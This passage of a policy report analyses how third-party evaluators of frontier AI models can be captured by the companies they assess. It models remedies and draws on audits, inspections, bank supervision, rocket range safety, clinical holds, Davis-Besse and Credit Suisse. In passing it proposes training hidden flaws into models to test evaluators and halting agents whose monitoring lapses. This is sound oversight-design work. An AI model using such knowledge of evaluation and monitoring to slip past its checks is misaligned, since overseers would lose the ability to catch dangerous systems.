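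In the stopping model, a group that watches the evaluator raises q, because it may notice that the evaluator stayed silent. The group does not have to attend every meeting. *Tripartism* describes an Australian consumer federation that could sit on only about 50 committees writing product standards at a time. It declined other invitations but asked for drafts and minutes. The standards body told the federation when consumers had something at stake, knowing that the federation would probably find out anyway and cause political trouble. A group watching an AI evaluator could similarly read its records and investigate only the surprising decisions.

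Ayres and Braithwaite also conclude that some capture is desirable. In their game, a regulator that has come to care about a company's profits has less reason to be harsh when the company cooperates, which helps both sides, but also less reason to retaliate when the company cheats. The stopping model gives a similar result, since an evaluator that ignores the client's losses entirely will order needless stops.

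It is unclear who should choose the group. *Tripartism* discusses having political parties name their preferred groups before an election, or giving every citizen a voucher to assign to a group. Both methods would give the chosen group some democratic legitimacy, but they would not ensure that it could understand a frontier model or keep the model's weights secret.

*Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, so giving such groups regulatory powers is unlikely to serve the general welfare. An AI safety group, for example, might depend on one wealthy donor, or want to stop all frontier development whatever the evidence. Letting the group see evidence and publish objections, but not order a stop, would limit the damage it could do while still making it risky for the evaluator to stay silent.

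### Making a stop less costly for the evaluator

Most remedies for capture try to reduce d or V. Their effects here are predictions from the model, which only field tests can confirm.

Random assignment reduces d because the company can no longer replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. It works less well if there are only two or three qualified evaluators, since the company will soon be assigned the same one again. It also doesn't affect any other business between the company and the evaluator. If the company's other contracts raise V from $20 million to $200 million, the threshold returns to 0.67 even with d at 0.05. This supports the demand in the researchers' open letter that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A very large firm such as Accenture would also have a bigger R, but R probably wouldn't grow in proportion to every contract the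 firm signs.

Pooled funding also reduces d, because the company cannot withhold a fee to punish a stop. In the plan that Tech Policy Press published, the fund would both select and pay the assessors. Companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each at 2025 levels. A fixed formula matters because companies could cut voluntary contributions after an unwelcome stop. But the fund's managers can still refuse to rehire an evaluator, so the evaluator may come to depend on them instead.

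Fixed terms protect an evaluator from dismissal, which reduces d while the term lasts. If the company has a say in renewal, the evaluator will become more reluctant to act against it as the term ends, so a single non-renewable term offers better protection. The Tech Policy Press plan would also rotate assessors away from a company after a set period. Tirole's theory supports this, because collusion is easier in a long relationship. However, rotation loses knowledge, as a new team may need months to understand systems that the old team already knew.

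A cooling-off period temporarily bars evaluators from working for a former client. It reduces V for individual employees, who may care more about a future job than about their employer's contracts. A general ban also removes the need to prove that a particular job was a reward. But a company can still hire an evaluator once the ban ends. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $1 million job offer that comes two years later is worth about $830,000 today. Longer bans reduce V further, but they also discourage people from becoming evaluators, because most of the alternative employers in the field are AI companies. Shares need a separate rule, because an evaluator who still owns part of a former employer loses money as soon as a stop lowers the company's value.

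### Making silence more costly

An evaluator that decides not to act can be required to record the decision and its reasons. This raises q, because a later investigator can see what the evaluator knew. The effect on a client-paid evaluator is substantial but insufficient:

| Change to the example | Evaluator's threshold |
|---|---|
| Client-paid evaluator, no change | 0.67 |
| Records raise q from 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.33 |
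| Silence is certain to come out (q = 1) | 0.20 |
| Assigned evaluator, no change | 0.067 |
| Assigned evaluator with q raised to 0.6 | 0.033 |

Even if exposure were certain, the client-paid evaluator's threshold for stopping a system would be twice the public's threshold of 0.10, so records cannot replace independence. If an evaluator is already independent, better records may make it too eager to stop systems, unless it is also penalized for needless stops.

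The record also has to list the tests the evaluator chose not to run. Otherwise an evaluator can protect itself by staying ignorant, as in Bac and Kucuksenel's second type of collusion. Someone outside the company also has to read the record, or q won't change.

In the model, an evaluator escapes blame once it orders a stop, but in practice it might still be blamed if the company's board secretly lifts the order and a disaster follows. If this happened half the time, ordering a stop would save the assigned evaluator only half of the expected loss qR, and its threshold would double from 0.067 to 0.133. Publishing the override, with the name of the person responsible, restores the evaluator's reason to act. It also makes the board more hesitant to lift a stop, though a determined board could still do so.

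### Several evaluators

Adding evaluators raises q, since one may expose what another ignored, and makes it harder for a company to win them all over. But the effect depends on how many must agree to order a stop. Suppose, again for illustration, that each evaluator would independently order a stop in 40% of the cases that need one and 5% of those that don't.

| Who can order the stop | Necessary stops ordered | Needless stops ordered |
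|---|---|---|
| A single evaluator | 40% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 78% | 14% |
| Any two of three together | 35% | 0.7% |

Requiring two of three evaluators to agree nearly eliminates needless stops but catches fewer dangerous systems than one evaluator working alone. Letting any of the three order a stop catches almost twice as many dangerous systems as a single evaluator would, but makes needless stops almost three times as common. A sensible compromise would let any evaluator order a short pause and require two to extend it. Each evaluator might still leave the unpleasant decision to the others, so each should have to record its own judgement before seeing theirs.

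These figures assume that the evaluators' mistakes are independent, so the group that assigns evaluators should look for differences in training and outlook as well as check for financial ties.

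## Experiments and statistical studies of auditors and inspectors

The incentive model predicts that evaluators will report danger more readily if the company they examine neither chooses nor pays them. Economists have tested a very similar arrangement with pollution auditors in India. Others have measured what happens when inspectors visit more often, when two supervisors take turns examining the same bank, and when testers compete for customers.

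### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that are likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private firm, which measures pollution on three visits and reports to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with strict safeguards on paper. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

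The market rewarded auditors who did very little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some people in the industry said a plant could get a report for as little as 10,000. At these prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely read them.

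The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
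- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. The table gives the share of particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

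| | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors in the reformed system still reported far more readings just below the limit than the rechecks found, so some false reporting continued.

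Nine audit firms worked under both the original and reformed systems in the first year, and 15 did so in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system. The terms of the job therefore changed what firms reported, and the difference was not due to the reform attracting more honest firms. An AI evaluator with a good reputation may likewise report differently depending on who hired it.

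### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

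A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this result. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had records of violations and high levels of other pollutants.

The proportion of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, while moderate offenders carried on much as before. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its penalties. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit.

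More truthful reports seem to have changed a plant's behaviour only when the plant expected the regulator to act on them. Under AI companies' current arrangements with evaluators, nobody has to act on the findings, so even truthful findings may not change what the companies do.

Each year, about 30% of the plants in the reformed system submitted no audit, a rate similar to that under the old system. Some of these plants disputed that the rules applied to them, and others accepted the risk of a penalty. Independent auditors cannot report on a plant they never examine, so an AI evaluator would also need a way to penalize companies that refuse access.

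### Why the trial cannot say which part worked

Every plant in the reformed system received the whole package, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. The researchers would have needed to compare plants with different combinations of the four parts. With 16 possible combinations, each would have had about 30 plants, too few for a useful estimate.

Some of the parts probably work only together. Central payment and rechecks would both be less effective if plants could still choose lenient auditors. If the researchers assigned auditors but nobody rechecked the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee without doing the work, or accept a bribe.

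Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system had been falling during 2009. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, at the start of 2010, when auditors became eligible for bonuses for accuracy. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful. But all the auditors in the reformed system became eligible at the same time, so another change at the start of the year could also explain the jump.

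The evidence that rechecks improve reporting is weaker. Audit firms with a recently rechecked client reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

The Gujarat trial did not test pooled funding without assignment and rechecks, so a proposal that pools funding for AI evaluators but omits the other two measures cannot rely on its result, though it might still help.

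Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. The benefit estimate relies on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Whether more inspections help

The same researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time, this one with the regulator's own inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Pande (2014), one of the researchers, reported in a summary of an earlier version that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for a violation. However, the 2018 paper found that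 compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers think the extra inspections achieved little because they were poorly targeted. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Random visits reached fewer of the extreme polluters that faced serious penalties. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with extra visits as in the other group.

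Duflo and colleagues then used a model based on the experiment to simulate other policies. In the simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, because the experiment did not directly compare the two policies. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, so better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

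This is consistent with the case for assigning auditors at random. In the audit trial, auditors were randomly assigned to plants so that plants could not pick a lenient one. The inspection experiment instead randomized which plants received extra visits, so inspectors could not use what they knew about the worst offenders. An AI evaluator could be assigned at random and still choose which models, training runs and records to examine. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI limits that choice. However, a captured evaluator could use the same freedom to avoid examining likely problems.

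Safety inspections in California had a clearer benefit. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on sales, credit ratings, employment, wages or company survival, although a study of this size could miss a small one.

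Random selection is important because inspectors often go where someone has recently been hurt. Injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so a simple comparison could make inspections look more effective than they are. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that studies without random selection can be highly inaccurate even when researchers adjust for differences between workplaces.

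The Californian and Gujarat results may differ partly because the studies measured different changes. The Californian study compared inspected workplaces with ones not chosen for inspection, while the Gujarat experiment added visits to an existing programme. Employers also gain from preventing injuries, which disrupt work and can raise insurance costs, whereas a factory in Gujarat had little to gain from cleaner rivers unless it expected a penalty. If these incentives explain the difference, more inspection of AI companies would do most to reduce faults that hurt the company itself, such as failures that drive away customers. Preventing dangers that fall mainly on outsiders would require penalties or stop orders as well as inspection.

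### Two supervisors for the same bank

In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining banks that have a state charter. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the two. The law sets the timetable, so a bank can't choose who examines it next, and a difference between supervisors is unlikely to reflect a difference between banks. According to a press article on the web page *Sumit Agarwal*, the study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Supervisors examined each bank every 12 or 18 months.

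*Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, although both were supposed to apply the same rules. State supervisors partly offset this by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse loans and other assets under federal supervision, which suggests that a company's own disclosures can depend on who will examine them.

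A stricter supervisor is not necessarily more accurate, but banks were more likely to get into severe trouble later if state supervisors had been more lenient towards them than federal supervisors had. This makes it harder to argue that the federal supervisors were simply too harsh. The finding is only a statistical association, because the rotation determined who examined a bank, not how lenient the state supervisors were.

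In an earlier version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues attributed part of the variation among states to capture by the industry. In the April 2013 version, they instead pointed to supervisors' concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for the theory that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. The evidence that state supervisors were more lenient is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why.

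State regulators disputed some of the data. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that they also suspected bias because two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve, a federal bank supervisor. According to the article, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation made 65% of the downgrades at the state banks it also supervises, and the states made 35%.

This study gives reason to doubt that preventing AI companies from choosing their evaluators will be enough to prevent leniency. Banks could not choose their examiners, and some examiners were still lenient. A state agency might similarly hesitate to halt a developer that employs thousands of local people, even if the agency's staff have no personal interest in the company.

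Alternating evaluators would at least help to expose such leniency. If the verifiers that developers chose under ARI's plan consistently gave more favorable reports on the same models than the verifiers the government assigned, officials would have a reason to investigate. Someone would still have to work out which verifier was right, and until then the developer would face conflicting demands.

### Competition among vehicle testers

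In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. The state fixes the price of the test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Owners whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and the lost repair work may be worth far more than the test fee.

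*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests from 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. With each car's make, model, age, mileage and location held constant, each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a facility raised its pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more competitor let through roughly 1% of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor probably had about three times the average effect.

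Areas with many garages might have higher pass rates for other reasons, such as garages learning tricks from their neighbours. To check, the researchers looked at 442 facilities that tested only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a city government or a utility. These facilities had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

Competition raised pass rates for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but had almost no effect on those for later cars. The older cars were easier to pass fraudulently. Mechanics can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this leaves some of its internal checks incomplete, and the test allowed two incomplete checks for the older cars and only one for later cars.

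Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not definitively show causation, because garages choose where to open. But new garages, which most needed customers, responded more strongly to competition than established ones did, which fits their explanation well. The researchers estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. The state did act against the problem, carrying out nearly 7,000 checks on garages in 2010, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109.

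In New York, competition lowered standards where customers could leave and the test was easy to manipulate. A market of licensed private AI verifiers would meet both conditions if developers chose their verifiers and the verifiers chose their own scenarios and scoring rules.

The Gujarat trial mostly supports this concern, because plants under the old system could shop around for auditors and often paid less than an honest audit cost. But Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that Gujarat auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They note that reputation may matter more in a market with few auditors, but doubt it is enough without regulatory oversight. The bank study suggests that checkers can be lenient even when they aren't competing for clients, so restricting competition would not solve the whole problem.

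### What does not carry over to AI

The auditors in Gujarat could not close a factory, but they sent readings to a regulator that could. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. The vehicle testers came closer to having a release gate, because a car that failed needed repairs and another test. But the owner could try a different garage, or get a one-year exemption after spending $450 on repairs that didn't solve the problem.

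The studies therefore provide better evidence about whether checkers tell the truth than about whether they would stop something expensive. A garage that fails a car risks losing perhaps a few thousand dollars of repair work a year. An evaluator that halts a frontier model could cost its client many millions, so the pressure to stay silent would be much greater. The reform in Gujarat shows that changing auditors' terms can make them more truthful, but not that the same terms would keep them truthful under that much pressure.

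Rechecks would also be harder to design for AI. A college could remeasure a factory's chimney with the same type of instrument to see whether the auditor's reading was plausible. A second AI evaluator can repeat a fixed set of prompts if the developer keeps the tested version of the model available, but it can't repeat a skilled red team's search for unknown faults in the same way. If one team finds a fault that another missed, the disagreement may reflect the first team's skill. A bonus for agreement, like the one in Gujarat, would then discourage the most valuable discoveries.

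One alternative is to plant a fault and see whether the evaluator reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that proposes a contract based on a similar idea, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and pays the supervisor according to whether the supervisor notices. For AI, a separate team could train a hidden flaw into a model in a closed test environment. This would show whether an evaluator finds and reports known kinds of flaws, but not whether it would recognise a new kind.

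AI also has too few companies for a trial like the one in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were working in the first year. Suppose researchers randomly assigned three of five frontier developers to a reformed system and left two under the old one. Even if all three then behaved better than the other two, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten, because there are only ten ways to choose the three.

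Researchers could get more data by randomising individual evaluations instead of companies. Half of the evaluators examining models with planted faults might work for the developer, and the other half for a pooled fund. Suppose the first group wrongly cleared 29% of the models and the second 5%, roughly the difference in false readings in Gujarat. About 35 independent evaluations in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The trial would need more evaluations if the same few evaluators did most of them, because their results would not be independent. Evaluators might also be more careful if they knew they were in an experiment.

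Catastrophes are also too rare to measure success by. The Californian researchers could count injuries, and surveyors in Gujarat could measure pollution after the audits. A trial of AI evaluators would have to measure something earlier, such as whether they report a fault or recommend a halt. A recommendation in a test has no consequences for the developer, so it would be weak evidence of what the same evaluator would do when a client wanted to release a real product.

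## Case histories of inspectors with the power to stop work

Inspectors in several industries can already stop work that costs millions of dollars a day. Some have used this power routinely, while others have held back until after a disaster or a near miss. Whether they used it depended less on their formal authority than on what happened if they did nothing, how much proof they needed, and how much disruption a stop would cause.

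### Rocket range safety

A rocket that veers off course can threaten a town within seconds. At the US Space Force's launch sites in Florida and California, a mission flight control officer can destroy a rocket in flight by radio. The officer works for the Space Force, not the launch company, and draws a government salary, although launch companies reimburse some of the site's costs.

The officer has little to decide during the flight. Before launch, analysts calculate where debris would fall if the rocket broke up at each moment, and they draw boundaries that protect populated areas. US licensing rules cap the expected number of people a launch may kill or seriously injure at 0.0001, or one for every 10,000 such launches. The flight rules typically require the officer to end the flight if:

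- the rocket crosses a boundary;
- it keeps flying straight up when it should have turned out to sea;
- the officer loses tracking data for so long that the rocket could have reached a protected area.

In September 2021, Firefly's first Alpha rocket lost one of its four engines soon after launching from California and later tumbled out of control. Range officers destroyed it over the Pacific.

The rule about lost data can also end a flight that is on course. Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket was about four minutes into a test flight from New Zealand in May 2017, and on course, when safety officials lost its tracking data and ended the flight. The company traced the data loss to a wrong setting in a contractor's ground equipment. The officials had still followed the rule correctly, because they could no longer tell where the rocket was going.

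The launch company cannot overrule the officer. Senior range officials can approve exceptions to the safety requirements, but they do so before the launch, when there is time to examine the reasons.

Onboard computers are now replacing the officer's radio command. SpaceX first relied on one for a Falcon 9 launch from Florida in February 2017. Engineers load the boundaries and rules before the flight, and the computer checks the rocket's position against them and destroys the rocket if it breaks a rule. The system needs no radio link. Nobody can sway the decision during the flight, so people exercise all their judgement beforehand, when they write and approve the rules.

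An automatic order can still fail to stop the vehicle promptly. When SpaceX's Starship lost control on its first full test flight in April 2023, the onboard system fired its explosives, but the rocket tumbled for about another 40 seconds before it broke up. For the most dangerous flights, US rules require a termination system with a reliability of 0.999, at 95% confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, by the 3/n rule. Engineers instead rely on duplicate parts, strict design standards and tests of each component.

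AI evaluators could not copy most of these rules, because a model's behaviour has no equivalent of a position on a map. The rule about lost data would carry over more easily. A company could agree to halt an agent whenever its monitors stopped recording the agent's actions, even without evidence of harm.

### Clinical trials: advice and orders

In many drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the new drug. A data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, examines the results during the trial. The trial's sponsor, usually a drug company, normally appoints and pays the members. The committee can recommend that the sponsor stop the trial, but cannot order it to.

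Sponsors have strong reasons to follow the advice. In December 2006 the committee for Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug, counted 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer had spent roughly $800 million on the drug, but within a day or so it ended the trial of about 15,000 patients and abandoned the drug. If it had continued, it would have been giving patients a drug its own committee considered dangerous, and a court could later have seen the warning.

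These committees also write their rules in advance, because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Suppose a committee looks at the data five times, at equal intervals, each time using the usual test, which has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. Its chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. A common method, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, avoids this increase by requiring much stronger evidence early in the trial. With five looks, the first requires a result that chance would produce about 5 times in a million, and the last requires one that chance would produce about 4 times in 100. Committees often accept weaker evidence when the drug seems harmful. An evaluator who tests every new version of an AI model also faces a growing chance of false alarms.

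A monitoring committee that disagrees with a trial's sponsor may need the support of a more powerful institution. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a trial held mainly in the United States. The trial's monitoring committee, set up by a US government health institute, told the company and the government that the figure might rest on outdated data. The institute made the concern public within a day, and AstraZeneca soon published a revised figure of 76%.

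A company that wants to test a new drug in people must send its plans to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days. The trial may then begin unless the FDA orders a clinical hold. The FDA can also use a clinical hold to suspend a trial that is already running.

The FDA can impose a hold if a trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk. Officials therefore don't have to prove that a drug is dangerous before they stop a trial. They can impose the hold by telephone, but must send written reasons within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to respond, but the trial cannot resume until the FDA agrees, even if the FDA misses that deadline. A new trial, however, can begin if the FDA does not respond.

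Holds are fairly common. Lapteva and Pariser (2016), two FDA officials, found that the agency had put about 9% of one year's new applications on hold. Their frequency makes holds easier to order, because a hold is a problem for the company to fix and no great disgrace. The FDA can also impose a partial hold, for instance on the highest dose.

Drug companies' fees pay for more than half of the FDA's work on human drugs. But Congress authorises the fees, and a company cannot withhold its payment because the FDA has put its trial on hold. The company can appeal the hold to more senior FDA officials. The main weakness is that the FDA normally keeps holds confidential, so the public hears of one only if the company announces it.

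A data monitoring committee sees trial results that the sponsor has agreed not to look at, whereas an AI developer usually knows more than its evaluator. A trial also has a comparison group, so the committee can count extra deaths. A company that releases a model to everyone at once has no such group. Releasing the model gradually to randomly chosen customers would create one, which could reveal common harms but not the risk of a rare catastrophe.

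### Davis-Besse: the order that was never sent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a reactor to shut down if it poses an undue risk to the public. Its resident inspectors work at every operating nuclear plant, much as embedded evaluators work inside an AI company. But Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the NRC had ordered an operating plant to close only once in 28 years. That was in 1987, after the NRC discovered control room staff asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.

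In early 2001, inspections at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina revealed cracks around some of the metal tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. If such a crack went all the way round, pressure could shoot the tube out and let cooling water escape. In August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the plants most at risk to inspect their tubes, which required a shutdown, by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. By mid-November the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was the only high-risk plant that had neither agreed to the deadline nor obtained an extension.

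FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002. It told the NRC that an extra shutdown would be expensive and might reduce the winter electricity supply. The NRC's staff drafted a shutdown order, its lawyers raised no objection, and the commissioners received the draft on 21 November.

*Davis-Besse* (Arora, 2013) reproduces a December 2002 report in which the NRC's Inspector General reconstructed what followed. Around 27 November, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft and asked what the company could do to persuade the NRC not to issue it. FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler and have someone ready to start emergency cooling.

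The next day, 12 to 16 NRC staff met and voted on whether to accept the offer. Three wanted to issue the order instead. The manager leading the meeting then asked whether they thought a tube would be ejected or some other serious event would occur before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely, and the NRC dropped the order. This second test was much easier for the company to meet, because weak evidence of danger may justify an inspection even when nobody expects an accident in the next 11 weeks.

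### Why the NRC held back, and what it missed

The deadline was hard to defend. NRC staff had chosen 31 December to give plants time to prepare, and the commissioners' assistants asked why the reactor would be less safe on 5 January. One engineer also thought the country had only two sets of the necessary inspection equipment, so the plant might have sat idle waiting for a set.

The NRC also believed it needed direct proof of a leak before it could order a shutdown for a rule violation. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. GAO called the NRC's position a "Catch-22" because nobody could get the proof without shutting down the reactor.

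The NRC's risk estimate made waiting look safe. The NRC put the chance of a tube failure that drained coolant at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such a failure would damage the reactor core at about 1 in 370. The product is about 1 in 18,500 per year, which the NRC converted to 1 in 200,000 for the seven weeks after the deadline. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had ignored corrosion in the calculation and had not analyzed the estimate's uncertainty. GAO also concluded that the risk exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted, a conclusion NRC (2004) called "not factually correct".

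Such a low estimate can make almost any stop look wasteful. If an early shutdown had cost, say, $20 million, a 1 in 200,000 risk of core damage would have justified it only if the damage cost more than $4 trillion.

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February. The cracks were no worse than the NRC had predicted. But in March workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's six-inch-thick lid. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked from the cracks and eaten away the steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

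The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. In the NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003), NRC chairman Richard Meserve rejected most of the findings as "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He said that the staff had agreed the cracks posed no significant safety concern, that the inspection had confirmed this, and that nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion. GAO could not settle how much cost had influenced the decision because the NRC had kept no record of key meetings. The NRC gave FirstEnergy its written reasons a year late.

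Meserve was right that the staff should not be blamed for failing to predict the hole, but inspectors found it while checking for something else. If FirstEnergy had needed to show that the whole lid was sound, safety would have depended less on the NRC guessing the right fault.

The resident inspectors had seen some of the signs. FirstEnergy had shown one inspector rust and boric acid on the lid in 2000, and boric acid had clogged the plant's air monitors. The inspectors did not realise what this meant and did not fully report it to colleagues who might have understood. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected Davis-Besse less. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the state of the reactor, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

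The NRC had been reluctant to impose a seven-week stop, but it was much firmer once the plant had shut down and the hole was public. To get approval to restart, FirstEnergy had to repair the reactor and convince the NRC that managers no longer put production before safety. The NRC kept the plant closed for two years, until it approved the restart in March 2004.

The Catch-22 would be less of a problem for AI, since evaluators can test a copy of a model while the original keeps serving customers. This works only if the company provides the copy, and a copy may not reproduce a failure that involves many agents working together. The NRC's task was easier in other respects, since it had known for about three decades that boric acid could corrode reactor parts. AI evaluators may face kinds of failure that nobody has seen before, so requiring them to prove a specific fault would protect the public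 even less than it did with the NRC.

### Credit Suisse: many warnings and few good options

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, examined Credit Suisse far more often than any outside evaluator examines an AI company. FINMA (2023) reports that it carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank from 2018 to 2022. In those reviews it made 382 demands for action, 113 of them about risks it classed as high or critical. Between 2012 and the bank's collapse in March 2023, it completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals.

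Credit Suisse could not dismiss FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which the industry funds through compulsory charges. But FINMA relied heavily on audit firms. *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (FINMA, 2023) explains that the bank hired the firm for its regular regulatory audits, with FINMA's approval. These audits took about 37,000 hours a year from 2020 to 2022. The International Monetary Fund had recommended that FINMA consider hiring the auditors directly. FINMA could also appoint separate investigators, and it used them more as the bank's problems grew.

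FINMA warned Credit Suisse repeatedly before the bank failed. It gave Credit Suisse its worst risk rating in 2020, and by 2022 its officials were meeting the bank's leaders several times a month and sometimes several times a week. FINMA required extra capital, intervened in the bank's management and pay, and restricted some of its business. In summer 2022 it told the bank to prepare to sell parts of itself, and later to prepare for a sale of the whole bank.

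FINMA says it "exhausted its options and legal powers". It could not impose fines or routinely publish its enforcement cases, and Switzerland had no special regime for holding named senior managers responsible. It could intervene in the bank's strategy only if it could show that the strategy created risks the bank had not sufficiently limited, for example by holding enough capital. This account is compatible with Rosenbacke and colleagues' criticism that FINMA never used its strongest power. Closing or forcibly restructuring a bank of that size could have caused the panic FINMA was trying to prevent, and its other measures were too weak.

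Fixed triggers did not solve this problem. Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements but still came close to insolvency when clients lost confidence and withdrew their money. An AI model could similarly pass every test in a stop rule while its developer got steadily worse at controlling it.

The emergency plans were also less useful than they had seemed. FINMA had approved the bank's recovery plan in 2022, but some of its measures could not be carried out as planned during the crisis. FINMA had a restructuring plan ready in March 2023, but the authorities judged that a takeover by the rival bank UBS would be faster and less risky. FINMA also ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of its bonds. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the order lacked a sufficient legal basis, and FINMA said it would appeal.

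FINMA has an interest in blaming Credit Suisse and the law. *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle* (Wenger, 2025) reports that a parliamentary inquiry also found that mismanagement had destroyed the bank, but concluded that the authorities should have been more alert to the danger. The inquiry criticised FINMA in particular for relaxing the bank's capital requirements in 2017. FINMA (2024) responded by repeating its request for the power to impose fines and intervene earlier.

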